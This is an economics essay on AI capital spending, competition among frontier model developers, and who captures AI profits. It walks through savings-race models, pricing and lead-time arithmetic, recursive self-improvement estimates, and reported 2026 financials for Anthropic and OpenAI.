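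Households therefore save to get ahead of one another. Since they are all alike, they all save more and nobody's share changes, so they give up consumption without gaining an advantage. The table shows the model's first-year interest rates under two forecasts of when such AI will arrive.

| Forecast and length of loan | AI labour shared equally | AI labour shared in proportion to wealth |
|---|---|---|
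| Cotra, one year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Cotra, thirty years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus, one year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus, thirty years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Making shares depend even more strongly on wealth has little further effect on the one-year rate. If shares rise with the fourth power of wealth, the rate is 10.87% with Cotra's forecast and 18.51% with the Metaculus forecast.

Interest rates normally stay close to the return on capital, but in this model they must be higher, because capital also gives its owner a claim on future AI labour and a bond doesn't. If bonds paid no more than capital, everyone would borrow to buy capital. The gap grows with the chance that AI arrives soon and with the value of the wages at stake.

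Maresca gives a formula for the gap but no single overall figure. The return on capital starts at about 3% and falls as households save, so the first-year gap should be at least roughly 7 percentage points under Cotra's forecast and 13 under the Metaculus forecast.

These numbers are hard to take literally. Households in the model begin by saving about 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme, and they all share the forecasts of people who follow AI closely. Real interest rates are far below 10%. The model also fixes the date when AI arrives and does not let saving add to the supply of AI labour. In reality, extra savings could pay for data centres and bring the benefits sooner, so the saving would be less wasteful than the model suggests. The model is more useful for showing that people who want a larger share of a fixed total may accept a low return on the capital they buy. Investors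 who buy AI shares for fear of being left out could do the same.

### Reasons inside the firm

Managers may also spend too much for reasons unrelated to rivals. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it when they should return it to shareholders. This could help explain the early build-out, since the largest technology companies had plenty of cash and few other places to invest tens of billions of dollars. It explains the latest spending less well, because that cash has nearly run out and the companies increasingly depend on lenders and new shareholders, who can refuse to fund more.

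Founder control removes another check on spending. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller share of the company, so other shareholders can't stop a project he believes in. Such a founder may waste shareholders' money or make a good long-term investment that impatient shareholders would have blocked. Microsoft has no controlling founder, yet it had the largest forecast increase in capex for 2026 among the four biggest spenders, so founder control isn't necessary for high spending.

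Managers' pay can also encourage overspending, especially if it includes share options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the shares and the option price both stand at 100, and a project will send the shares to 140 or 50 with equal probability. The average is 95, so shareholders should reject the project. The manager's option pays 40 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 20, so the manager gains from approving it. Ordinary shares don't create this incentive, because managers who hold them share the losses. Managers may also expect less blame for a mistake that every competitor made. These motives are plausible for AI, but they are hard to distinguish from sincere optimism, since a manager with either would approve the same data centre.

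### What executives have said

In July 2024, Alphabet had just spent $13.2 billion on capex in a quarter, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, and someone on its earnings call asked whether it might build too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", according to Fierce Network (2024). By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's quarterly capex had reached $51.4 billion.

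Pichai was comparing two risks and did not promise a particular return. A firm would reason this way if it feared losing its old business, but also if it expected strong demand and didn't want to turn customers away. The comparison also depends on how much an overbuilt data centre would still be worth. Heffernan (2026), in *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated*, argues that Alphabet can move its equipment between research, cloud customers and new products. That limits the loss if demand for one use is weak, but not if demand for AI is weak everywhere.

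In a podcast interview in February 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted an overbuild because everybody would race to add energy and computing power.

By 2026 executives were talking more about customers. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that demand for AI infrastructure and services had helped raise cloud revenue by 82% in a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026), Jassy told analysts on 29 October that Amazon had a "clear line of sight to attractive financial returns". Growing orders may well explain the change. But shareholders have also become more worried about overspending, which gives executives a reason to talk about returns whatever their private motives.

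### Telling a race from confidence in returns

A company racing its rivals should adjust its spending to their announcements, rather than to its own orders as a confident company would. In late October 2026, Microsoft lowered its annual spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, while Amazon kept its forecast at $220 billion after spending about $20 billion more in the quarter than analysts expected. This is slight evidence against simple imitation, but the cut was only 3%, and a shortage of chips or power could also explain it.

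An observer can also compare what a company has promised to buy with what its customers have promised to pay. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, while Heffernan puts its cloud backlog (contracted sales it has yet to deliver) at $561 billion. The difference doesn't prove that Alphabet is racing, because it also needs equipment for its own search, advertising and research, and the two totals may cover different periods. Commitments that kept growing faster than the backlog would be stronger evidence of racing.

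Returns on equipment already in use would be more useful evidence. Jassy says that Amazon's servers pay for themselves in just under three years and last at least five or six. If they earn the same amount every year, a five-year life implies an annual return of about 20%, and a four-year life about 13%. Pershing Square concludes that the hyperscalers are investing to grow and not only to defend themselves, but fund managers have reason to sound confident when writing to their own shareholders. Amazon's payback figure also leaves out the buildings and doesn't show what the next server will earn. A race would make the last dollar of spending unprofitable, even if earlier spending was profitable.

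A company's attitude to shared limits may be the best clue to whether competition is pushing its spending beyond what expected profit justifies. A company trapped in a race would gain from a limit that also bound its rivals, though it would refuse to slow down alone, while a company that expects a good return on every dollar would lose profit under any limit on its spending. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (June 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita, who worked on the research, told the University of Chicago that firms may support industry-wide rules because these reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

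Support for regulation in general is weaker evidence, since a large company might expect new rules to burden its smaller competitors more. Signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies made in September 2026, is also weak evidence. The accord covers safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed. If a company publicly backed a binding cap on everyone's computing power, including its own, that would be much better evidence that it was spending more than it wanted to.

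## Who would capture the profits from advanced AI?

Models that treat AI development as a contest take the winner's profits as given. In practice, what a developer can charge depends on how many rivals sell something nearly as good. The cost of training favours a few large firms, but imitation and easy switching push prices down towards the cost of running the AI models.

### How training costs limit the number of firms

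In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide a developer's costs into a large one-time sum to train a general model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each kind of work, and a low running cost for every answer. A trained model is a file, so a second copy costs almost nothing. A developer with ten times as many customers can spread the same training cost over ten times the sales, and it can sell the same model to programmers, travel agents and hospitals.

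The cost of training limits how many firms can survive. Suppose customers pay developers 100 a year more than it costs to run the models, and staying at the frontier costs each firm 20 a year. The market can then support five firms. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples to 60 while that surplus doubles to 200, the market can support three. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

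In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether costs or sales will grow faster. They cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models grew about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years, and report that AI companies' revenue has also grown about threefold a year. On these figures, the number of firms the market can support has stayed roughly the same. The comparison is loose, because the cost estimate usually covers only the final training run, while the revenue figure includes money spent on running the models.

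High costs also haven't kept out well-funded newcomers. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

A market with few firms may still not be very profitable. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites the economist Shapiro's warning that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power. Three developers with nearly identical models could compete away their profits as completely as thirty developers could.

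### What pushes prices towards running costs

Economists call the extreme case Bertrand competition. If two firms sell the same thing at a price of 100, with a running cost of 40, either can take all the customers by charging 99. The other then charges 98, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 40, which leaves neither firm any money to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in 2024, when the leading developers' prices reportedly barely covered their running costs.

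Epoch AI found that the lead in model capability changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. Once an open-weight model catches up, any company with suitable chips can sell access to it. Companies that do this don't have to recover the cost of training. The seminar summary in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) names DeepInfra, Fireworks and Groq among them.

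*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies what businesses pay for models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many developers' models through one connection. It finds that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability. A 2026 journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold.

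However, Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an abstract of the same research, reports that the average price customers pay, weighted by usage, has stayed relatively flat. If last year's best model has fallen in price from 10 to 1 while this year's best costs 10, a customer who always buys the best still pays 10. If the new model also produces more text to complete a job, the price of a finished task may rise. Developers can therefore keep charging high prices, but only for models that are still ahead.

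Customers' habits also protect prices. The 90% discount on open-weight models hasn't driven closed models out of the market, and Demirer and colleagues find that no single model leads in every use. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that two of Google's Gemini models expanded the market without obviously taking sales from others. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found that each model's list price barely changed between August 2025 and February 2026, which is inconsistent with a continuous price war. Limited capacity protects prices too, since a firm that is short of chips gains nothing by undercutting a rival whose customers it can't serve. That protection will weaken if the data centres now under construction create a surplus of capacity.

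Most firms in Demirer and colleagues' data concentrate their use on one model, although more of them now try several. The leading models still change often, so customers seem willing to switch. The OpenRouter data probably overstate this willingness, because OpenRouter users can change models with little technical work, while a bank that has built its software and staff training around one developer would find switching harder.

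Revenue has also shifted quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI, and Korinek and Vipra grouped Anthropic with the "others" in their chart. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, gives revenue run rates of about $24 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and more than $47 billion for Anthropic in May. The companies may count sales through cloud providers differently, and either figure may have gone out of date within months, but an early lead in sales didn't guarantee a lasting one.

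### How long a lead must last to repay a model

Suppose a developer's new model costs $40 million a week to run and brings in $100 million a week while it is the best available. The remaining $60 million a week would cover a final training run that cost $100 million in less than two weeks.

However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with experiments using the other 90%. If the same split applies here, the developer has to recover $1 billion for the final run and experiments together, which takes almost 17 weeks at $60 million a week.

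With a typical lead of seven weeks, the model would earn $420 million before a rival overtook it. Suppose it then earns $30 million a week until open-weight models catch up after about four months, and $10 million a week after that:

| Period | Weekly profit before research costs | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–7, in the lead | $60 million | $420 million |
| Weeks 8–17, behind another closed model | $30 million | $720 million |
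| Weeks 18–45, level with open-weight models | $10 million | $1,000 million |

The developer breaks even after 45 weeks, by which time it has probably paid for at least one successor. If it had twice as many customers on the same terms, it would break even in week 10. So a firm with a very large market can recover its costs with a short lead, but a smaller firm could lose money on an equally good model.

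The size of the lead matters as well as its length. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), the price *p* that buyers will pay depends on the quantity sold, *t*, and the model's quality, *q*:

p = ω f(q) − δt

Here *f* converts quality into value for buyers, ω sets how much they pay for that value, and δ sets how fast the price falls as sales grow. If a rival with quality q₀ sells at running cost, a leader selling the same quantity can charge at most ω(f(q) − f(q₀)) more, and its profit comes entirely from this difference. A model far better than all earlier ones therefore earns its maker little if it is only slightly better than the next best.

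### What each layer of the industry can charge for

Chip designers have had the strongest position. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and several companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment are also close to monopolies. A price war between developers doesn't hurt Nvidia as long as they all need its processors. The main threat to Nvidia comes from its customers. Google already supplies Anthropic with processors that Google designed, and Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own chips.

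Cloud companies sell computing power to whichever developer wins. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO dreams may be eclipsed by the cloud*, an opinion piece, argues that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can profit whether a business uses Claude, ChatGPT or a cheap Chinese open-weight model, while OpenAI and Anthropic can't. Demirer and colleagues' estimates give some support to this. They estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a 10% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 10%. The developer's revenue hardly changes, but the developer needs about 10% more computing power to serve the extra use. Unless its models have also become cheaper to run, the price cut moves money from the developer to the cloud company. Cloud companies are also vulnerable, because they compete with one another and must keep very expensive data centers full.

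Frontier developers need more than a temporary lead to justify their share prices. Peterson calculates how much annual revenue each would need ten years from now to be worth what investors paid in 2026, which was $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. The answer, in billions of dollars, depends on the return investors require and on how much of each dollar of revenue eventually remains as cash after operating costs, taxes and investment:

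| Required return | Cash left from revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| 15% | 40% | 797 | 879 |
| 10% | 25% | 571 | 638 |
| 10% | 40% | 347 | 386 |

In the first row, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. Investors who paid these prices on such assumptions were counting on a position that lasts for decades, although the lead in this market has typically lasted seven weeks. They may expect each company to earn money from many successive models, rather than from a lasting lead, because of its brand, its customers' habits or its ability to keep up.

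Peterson also considers income beyond selling access to models. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing and payments that depend on results, and OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings, which lets it share in another business's returns. A developer whose model helped discover a drug might negotiate a royalty on its sales. But Peterson draws on the economist David Teece's argument that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it. A drug company that can run clinical trials and has factories and a sales force would be hard for an AI developer to replace, and it could choose among several developers.

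Application sellers can also profit if they control something scarce, such as a hospital's records system or the trust of thousands of law firms. They can switch to a cheaper model and keep the savings. A seller whose product is little more than an interface to someone else's model has no such protection, and the model's developer may copy the product. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will build AI systems alongside customers, which brings it closer to the application sellers' business.

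*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts data and research as separate layers of the supply chain, and some of the profit goes to them too. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and take years to train, so developers bid up their pay. Part of the value of a developer's lead over its competitors may go to the salaries of the people who created it.

### Cloud companies as owners and suppliers

Amazon and Alphabet are each a shareholder, supplier and rival of Anthropic, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, sees conflicts of interest in these overlapping roles.

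A cloud company that owns a small part of a developer has a reason to take its profit as a supplier rather than as a shareholder. Suppose it owns 15% and can charge the developer $10 billion more a year without losing it as a customer. It collects the extra $10 billion, but its share of the developer's profit falls by $1.5 billion. It gains $8.5 billion, which the developer's other shareholders lose. If it owned the whole developer, the higher charge would not change its total profit.

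Competition between cloud companies limits how much profit any of them can take from AI developers. Korinek and Vipra worried in 2024 that Microsoft could stifle OpenAI, because it was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was building competing models. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, which gives it more bargaining power, although its long contracts make it hard to leave any of them quickly. Microsoft still has a claim on OpenAI's profits. According to Peterson, OpenAI will also pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, under an agreement amended in April 2026.

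Owning several layers of the supply chain can also lower prices. If a chip maker, a cloud company and a developer each add a mark-up, the final price may be so high that all three would earn more by charging less. An integrated company can remove the extra mark-ups, which helps customers but puts developers without their own chips or data centres at a disadvantage.

Cloud companies' shares in AI developers work as insurance. The shares gain value if developers keep prices high, and if a price war wipes out developers' profits, customers use more AI and the cloud companies' data centres are busier. The insurance fails if customers want less AI than expected, because the shares and the cloud business would then lose value together.

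### How much innovators usually keep

Customers normally gain more than the industry as a whole does. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the social value of the technological advances of the late twentieth century. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, through lower prices and better products. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, cite his figure as around 3%.

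Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure what American consumers gain from AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 2,000 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money, picked at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers they estimated that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the total to $183 billion for July 2026, based on more users but a slightly lower value for each.

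For comparison, they estimate that companies' worldwide revenue from consumers in 2025 was $14.2 billion, about 8% of the combined total for March. Only part of that revenue is profit. Collis used a similar method for 2024 in a set of slides and calculated that consumers received about 93% of the gains in the United States.

These estimates are rough. The questions were hypothetical, and a minority of enthusiasts raised the average, since half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11. The $14.2 billion comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner of end-user spending on generative AI models, which may include spending by businesses. The survey also asked people to give up every AI tool at once. Someone who would need $124 to go without AI for a month might switch from ChatGPT to Gemini for almost nothing, and respondents used 2.6 different products on average. The $172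 billion is therefore a poor guide to what any one developer could charge.

Nordhaus's 2% share would leave little for investors. In the first row of Peterson's table, the two companies together would generate about $697 billion of cash a year. For that to be 2% of the value they created, the total would have to be about $35 trillion a year, roughly a third of the world economy today. In the last row, the cash is about $293 billion and the total almost $15 trillion. These totals are somewhat too high, because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on capital, while Peterson's cash flow also includes that normal return.

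AI developers may keep more than 2% of the value they create. Many past inventions were easy to copy once they were on sale, but a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers see only its answers. Developers can also charge for each use. If only a few firms can afford to train an AI that does whole jobs, they might keep its price not far below the wages it replaces. At a 10% share, the value needed in Peterson's first case would fall to about $7 trillion a year.

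None of this helps a developer if a rival offers the same system. Competition would drive the price down towards running costs, and the savings would pass to the companies that use AI and then, as those companies compete, to their customers. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over many innovations, some of which made their owners very rich, so it is a reasonable starting point for AI as a whole but a poor guide to the profits of a firm that manages to escape competition.

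### Could one developer's lead become permanent?

The strongest reason to expect one developer to pull away from its rivals is that AI may speed up AI research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal models improves its next model faster than rivals can. As long as further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly, the gap could widen until the leader has a monopoly.

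Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Their measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The calculation follows one round of the loop:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both grown about threefold a year, so 1% more effort eventually brings about 1% more efficient algorithms.
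2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. For one extra point to produce at least one more, it must therefore raise research effort by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score makes engineers at most about 9% more productive. They base this on a report from Anthropic's engineers that Claude had made them four times as productive, after a period in which its models' score rose by 16 points. At 9% a point, each point of progress leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about 0.3 more, and the further gains shrink toward zero. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. However, the effect of each point is probably growing, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work rose a hundredfold in six months.

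A lead grows under the same condition that makes acceleration self-sustaining, which is that the total strength of the feedback, *E*, is above 1. Suppose two developers have equal staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, and the efficiency of each one's algorithms, *A*, grows by *c* × *A*^*E* a year. The leader's algorithms start out twice as efficient as the follower's, which improve at first at a pace that would triple their efficiency in a year. After two years, the leader's algorithms are 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's if *E* is 0.8, still twice as efficient if *E* is 1, and 3.7 times as efficient if *E* is 1.2.

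By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, AI is speeding up research at every developer but not yet making leads permanent. The 17 changes of leader are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence about the future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that rapid progress can also happen without self-amplifying feedback. In a note about their paper for the research organisation METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team write that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities" and that their calibration is very loose.

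A company with a growing technical lead might still earn less than its investors hope. If the need to run experiments slows research, better AI researchers will produce more ideas than the available chips can test, and the owners of chips and data centres can charge more for access. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at the work most businesses would pay for. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

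The leader would also have to decide whether to sell its best model. Selling it would bring in money for more chips, but rivals' engineers could then use it in their own research. Keeping it inside the company would protect the lead but give up that revenue. Alphabet could afford to keep a model internal for much longer than Anthropic or OpenAI, because its advertising business would still fund its research.

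## Are frontier developers profitable today?

Anthropic has made an operating profit in one of the seven quarters for which it has published results. OpenAI's recent revenue is lower and its losses are much larger. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Google DeepMind, so these two companies provide most of the evidence on whether training and selling frontier models is profitable.

Operating profit leaves out interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Net profit includes them, which makes a very large difference at Anthropic. The table is in billions of dollars.

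| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.39 | 4.59 | 16.29 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Operating result | −2.98 | −8.06 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Charge on convertible notes and similar instruments | −5.4 | −34.3 | −72.4 | −21.9 | −94.3 |
| Net result | −8.3 | −41.9 | −80.7 | −23.3 | −104.0 |

These figures come from press coverage of Anthropic's amended prospectus. The main sources are Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) for revenue and operating results up to June, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) for the charges, Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) for the net losses, and The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) for the third quarter. The outlets agree, but they all took their numbers from the same filing,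 so their agreement doesn't confirm the accounts.

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than the company had expected. In late 2025 its most optimistic forecast for 2026 was $15.2 billion, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). It passed that figure in six months. Revenue growth has since slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 to 47% between the second and third.

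### How Anthropic lost $104 billion without spending it

Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes. Suppose a company borrows $100 with a note that the lender can exchange for ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If investors later value the shares at $25 each, the lender could exchange the note for $250 of shares. The company then has to raise the debt in its accounts from $100 to $250 and report a $150 loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money.

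Anthropic's charge grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 because investors kept valuing the company more highly. The charge is therefore not evidence that customers pay too little for Claude.

The charge does reflect a real cost to the earlier shareholders. If the company in the example had waited and sold shares at $25, it could have raised its $100 by issuing four shares instead of ten. But the noteholders gained what those shareholders lost, and none of it was spent on making AI. thezvi suggests treating the notes as already converted into shares, which is sensible for judging the business itself. Without the charge, the nine-month net loss is about $9.7 billion, of which $1.3 billion is operating losses. The rest probably comes from other costs of raising money.

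By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts its free cash flow for the first half of the year at $3.4 billion, despite an operating loss of $693 million. Part of the gap is $2.2 billion of stock-based pay, which dilutes shareholders but uses no cash.

### One profitable quarter

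In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion. The next quarter it lost $567 million. The company blamed the reversal mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, The Tribune reports. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which it would have made about $1.4 billion. The expensive computing still hurt profitability, since Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which appears to exclude such non-cash costs, fell from 19% of revenue to 15%.

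Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). So in the second quarter it was using capacity it had ordered when it expected far fewer customers. By Tom's Hardware's figures, revenue per dollar of computing costs had risen from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08. It fell to about $1.71 in the third quarter, when computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion.

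The second-quarter profit shows that a frontier developer's revenue can cover everything it spends in a quarter, including research on future models. It is much weaker evidence that the company can do this regularly, because demand had risen faster than costs could. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, thinks Anthropic could return to profit for a quarter or two before slipping back into losses. Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing in the near term and expects its margins to fluctuate as new capacity arrives.

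The Tribune reports that about $447.5 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments for computing capacity come due before December 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, Anthropic would need about $180 billion of revenue a year to stay near break-even, more than two and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

### What it costs to serve customers

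In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on inference for paying customers (running trained models to answer their requests). That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. In 2024, according to The Decoder, it spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it earned.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the 85% margin leaves out some significant costs. Cloud companies that resell Claude take a cut, which Anthropic counts as a marketing cost. After these fees and other marketing, Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. The margin also excludes free access to Claude, which cost up to $640 million in the half-year. Anthropic runs all its computing as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost between customers and research, so outsiders can't check the split. The margin may narrow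 if capacity becomes plentiful, since Anthropic earned it while customers wanted more computing than the company could supply.

### How each model can pay while the company loses money

Suppose a model costs 1 to develop and earns 2 the next year, net of running costs. Its successor costs 10 and earns 20, and the one after that costs 100 and earns 200. In the fourth year the developer stops increasing its spending.

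| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Company's result | Profit on last year's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | −8 | +1 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 | −80 | +10 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | +100 | +100 |

Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses more each year until its spending levels off. If each model earns *m* times its cost and the next model costs *g* times as much, the company makes a profit only in years when *m* is greater than *g*. In this example, *m* is always 2 and *g* is 10 until the fourth year.

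A model is profitable only if customers use it for long enough. If a better rival takes all its customers after four months, the model earns 0.67 and never recovers its cost. Few models lose every customer that quickly, but the typical lead is seven weeks, so developers can't delay for long.

Falling prices can have the same effect. Suppose the first model's 2 comes from sales of 4 minus running costs of 2. If competition cuts prices by a quarter and usage stays the same, sales fall to 3, leaving 1 after running costs, just enough to recover the model's cost.

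A halt in growth is worse, because the developer has already paid for a model built for a larger market. If customers spend only as much on the third model as they did on the second, it earns 20 and loses 80, far more than the combined profit of 11 from the first two. When costs rise tenfold with each model, the newest always costs more than all the earlier ones combined. A record of profitable models is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be profitable.

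Whether a model looks profitable also depends on what the 1, 10 and 100 include. A developer could call nearly any popular model profitable by counting only the cost of the final training run and leaving out the much larger cost of experiments.

### Is training an investment or a running cost?

American accounting rules generally require companies to deduct research spending from profit in the year they spend it. A company that builds a factory can spread the cost over the factory's life. A developer that could spread the cost of training its models the same way would report higher profits while its spending was growing, as in the example above. The argument for doing so is that training, like building a factory, comes before the sales it makes possible.

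But AI models lose their commercial value much faster than factories do. OnlyCFO reports that models released in the six months to September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Most software companies also record development costs as research spending, but they can sell the resulting product for years. If Anthropic stopped developing models, much of its revenue would probably disappear within a year, so at least part of its research spending is closer to a running cost.

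As an illustration, OnlyCFO moved half of Anthropic's research spending into the cost of serving customers. This lowered the share of revenue left after that cost in the first half of 2026 from 85% to about 55.5%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary. Moving all of the research spending would leave about 26%, before marketing and administration.

If models last about six months, a fairer test is whether one half-year's sales cover the previous half-year's research. OnlyCFO's calculation implies that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026. Since its operating loss was $0.7 billion, its revenue exceeded its other operating costs by about $9.0 billion. Its total operating costs in the second half of 2025 were about $9.4 billion, and research was only part of that. The models Anthropic sold in early 2026 therefore probably paid for the research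 behind them, though they didn't quite pay for the research on their successors.

This test is rough because some of the research behind those models took place in 2026, and some of the 2025 research may still be useful years from now. It also covers a period when revenue was more than doubling each quarter, or close to it, and would have been much harder to pass if revenue had been flat.

### Anthropic's dependence on a few customers

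By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. But the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, and 21% in the third quarter, according to OnlyCFO. In 2025, just two customers provided 24%.

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that many large customers have no long-term contract. Since most pay by usage, they could cut their spending quickly. Customers from a year earlier, not counting individual subscribers, now spend about nine times as much as they did then, so they have had little time to judge whether most of their spending is worthwhile.

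Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), which cites Reuters. In 2026, 5% to 7% of its revenue came from companies breaking its terms of use. OnlyCFO thinks most were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. If so, enforcing the terms would cost Anthropic perhaps $2 billion in revenue over nine months, while letting these companies continue would help its rivals catch up.

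Anthropic warns investors that it has lost money every year since its founding and may never earn enough to sustain a profit (Cabot Wealth, *Anthropic’s S-1*, 2026). It also warns that its growth may not last and that it may need more financing sooner than expected (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026). Most prospectuses include such warnings, so they are weak evidence of trouble by themselves.

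The slower third quarter makes the warning about growth more credible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and its other products is close to saturation. Cabot Wealth found the prospectus's customer case studies impressive in software and the life sciences but not elsewhere. If demand from programmers is nearly saturated and other office workers are slow to adopt AI, revenue could flatten just as the new computing capacity arrives. One quarter isn't enough to tell, because a shortage of capacity also limits sales and, according to thezvi, rivals had better models for part of the summer.

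### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI is still private and hasn't filed accounts with the regulator, so its 2025 results come from a leaked audited statement, which capefearadvisors says the Financial Times verified. On revenue of $13.07 billion, OpenAI lost $20.92 billion from its operations and $60.4 billion overall. It spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent slightly more that year, about $2.76 per dollar, so the two companies diverged only in 2026.

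OpenAI's 2026 figures are all unaudited, and most come from unnamed people or documents shown to investors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a report that OpenAI had $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter and an operating margin of about minus 122%, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on $4.7 billion of revenue in the same quarter. Augment cautions that the two companies may use different accounting methods.

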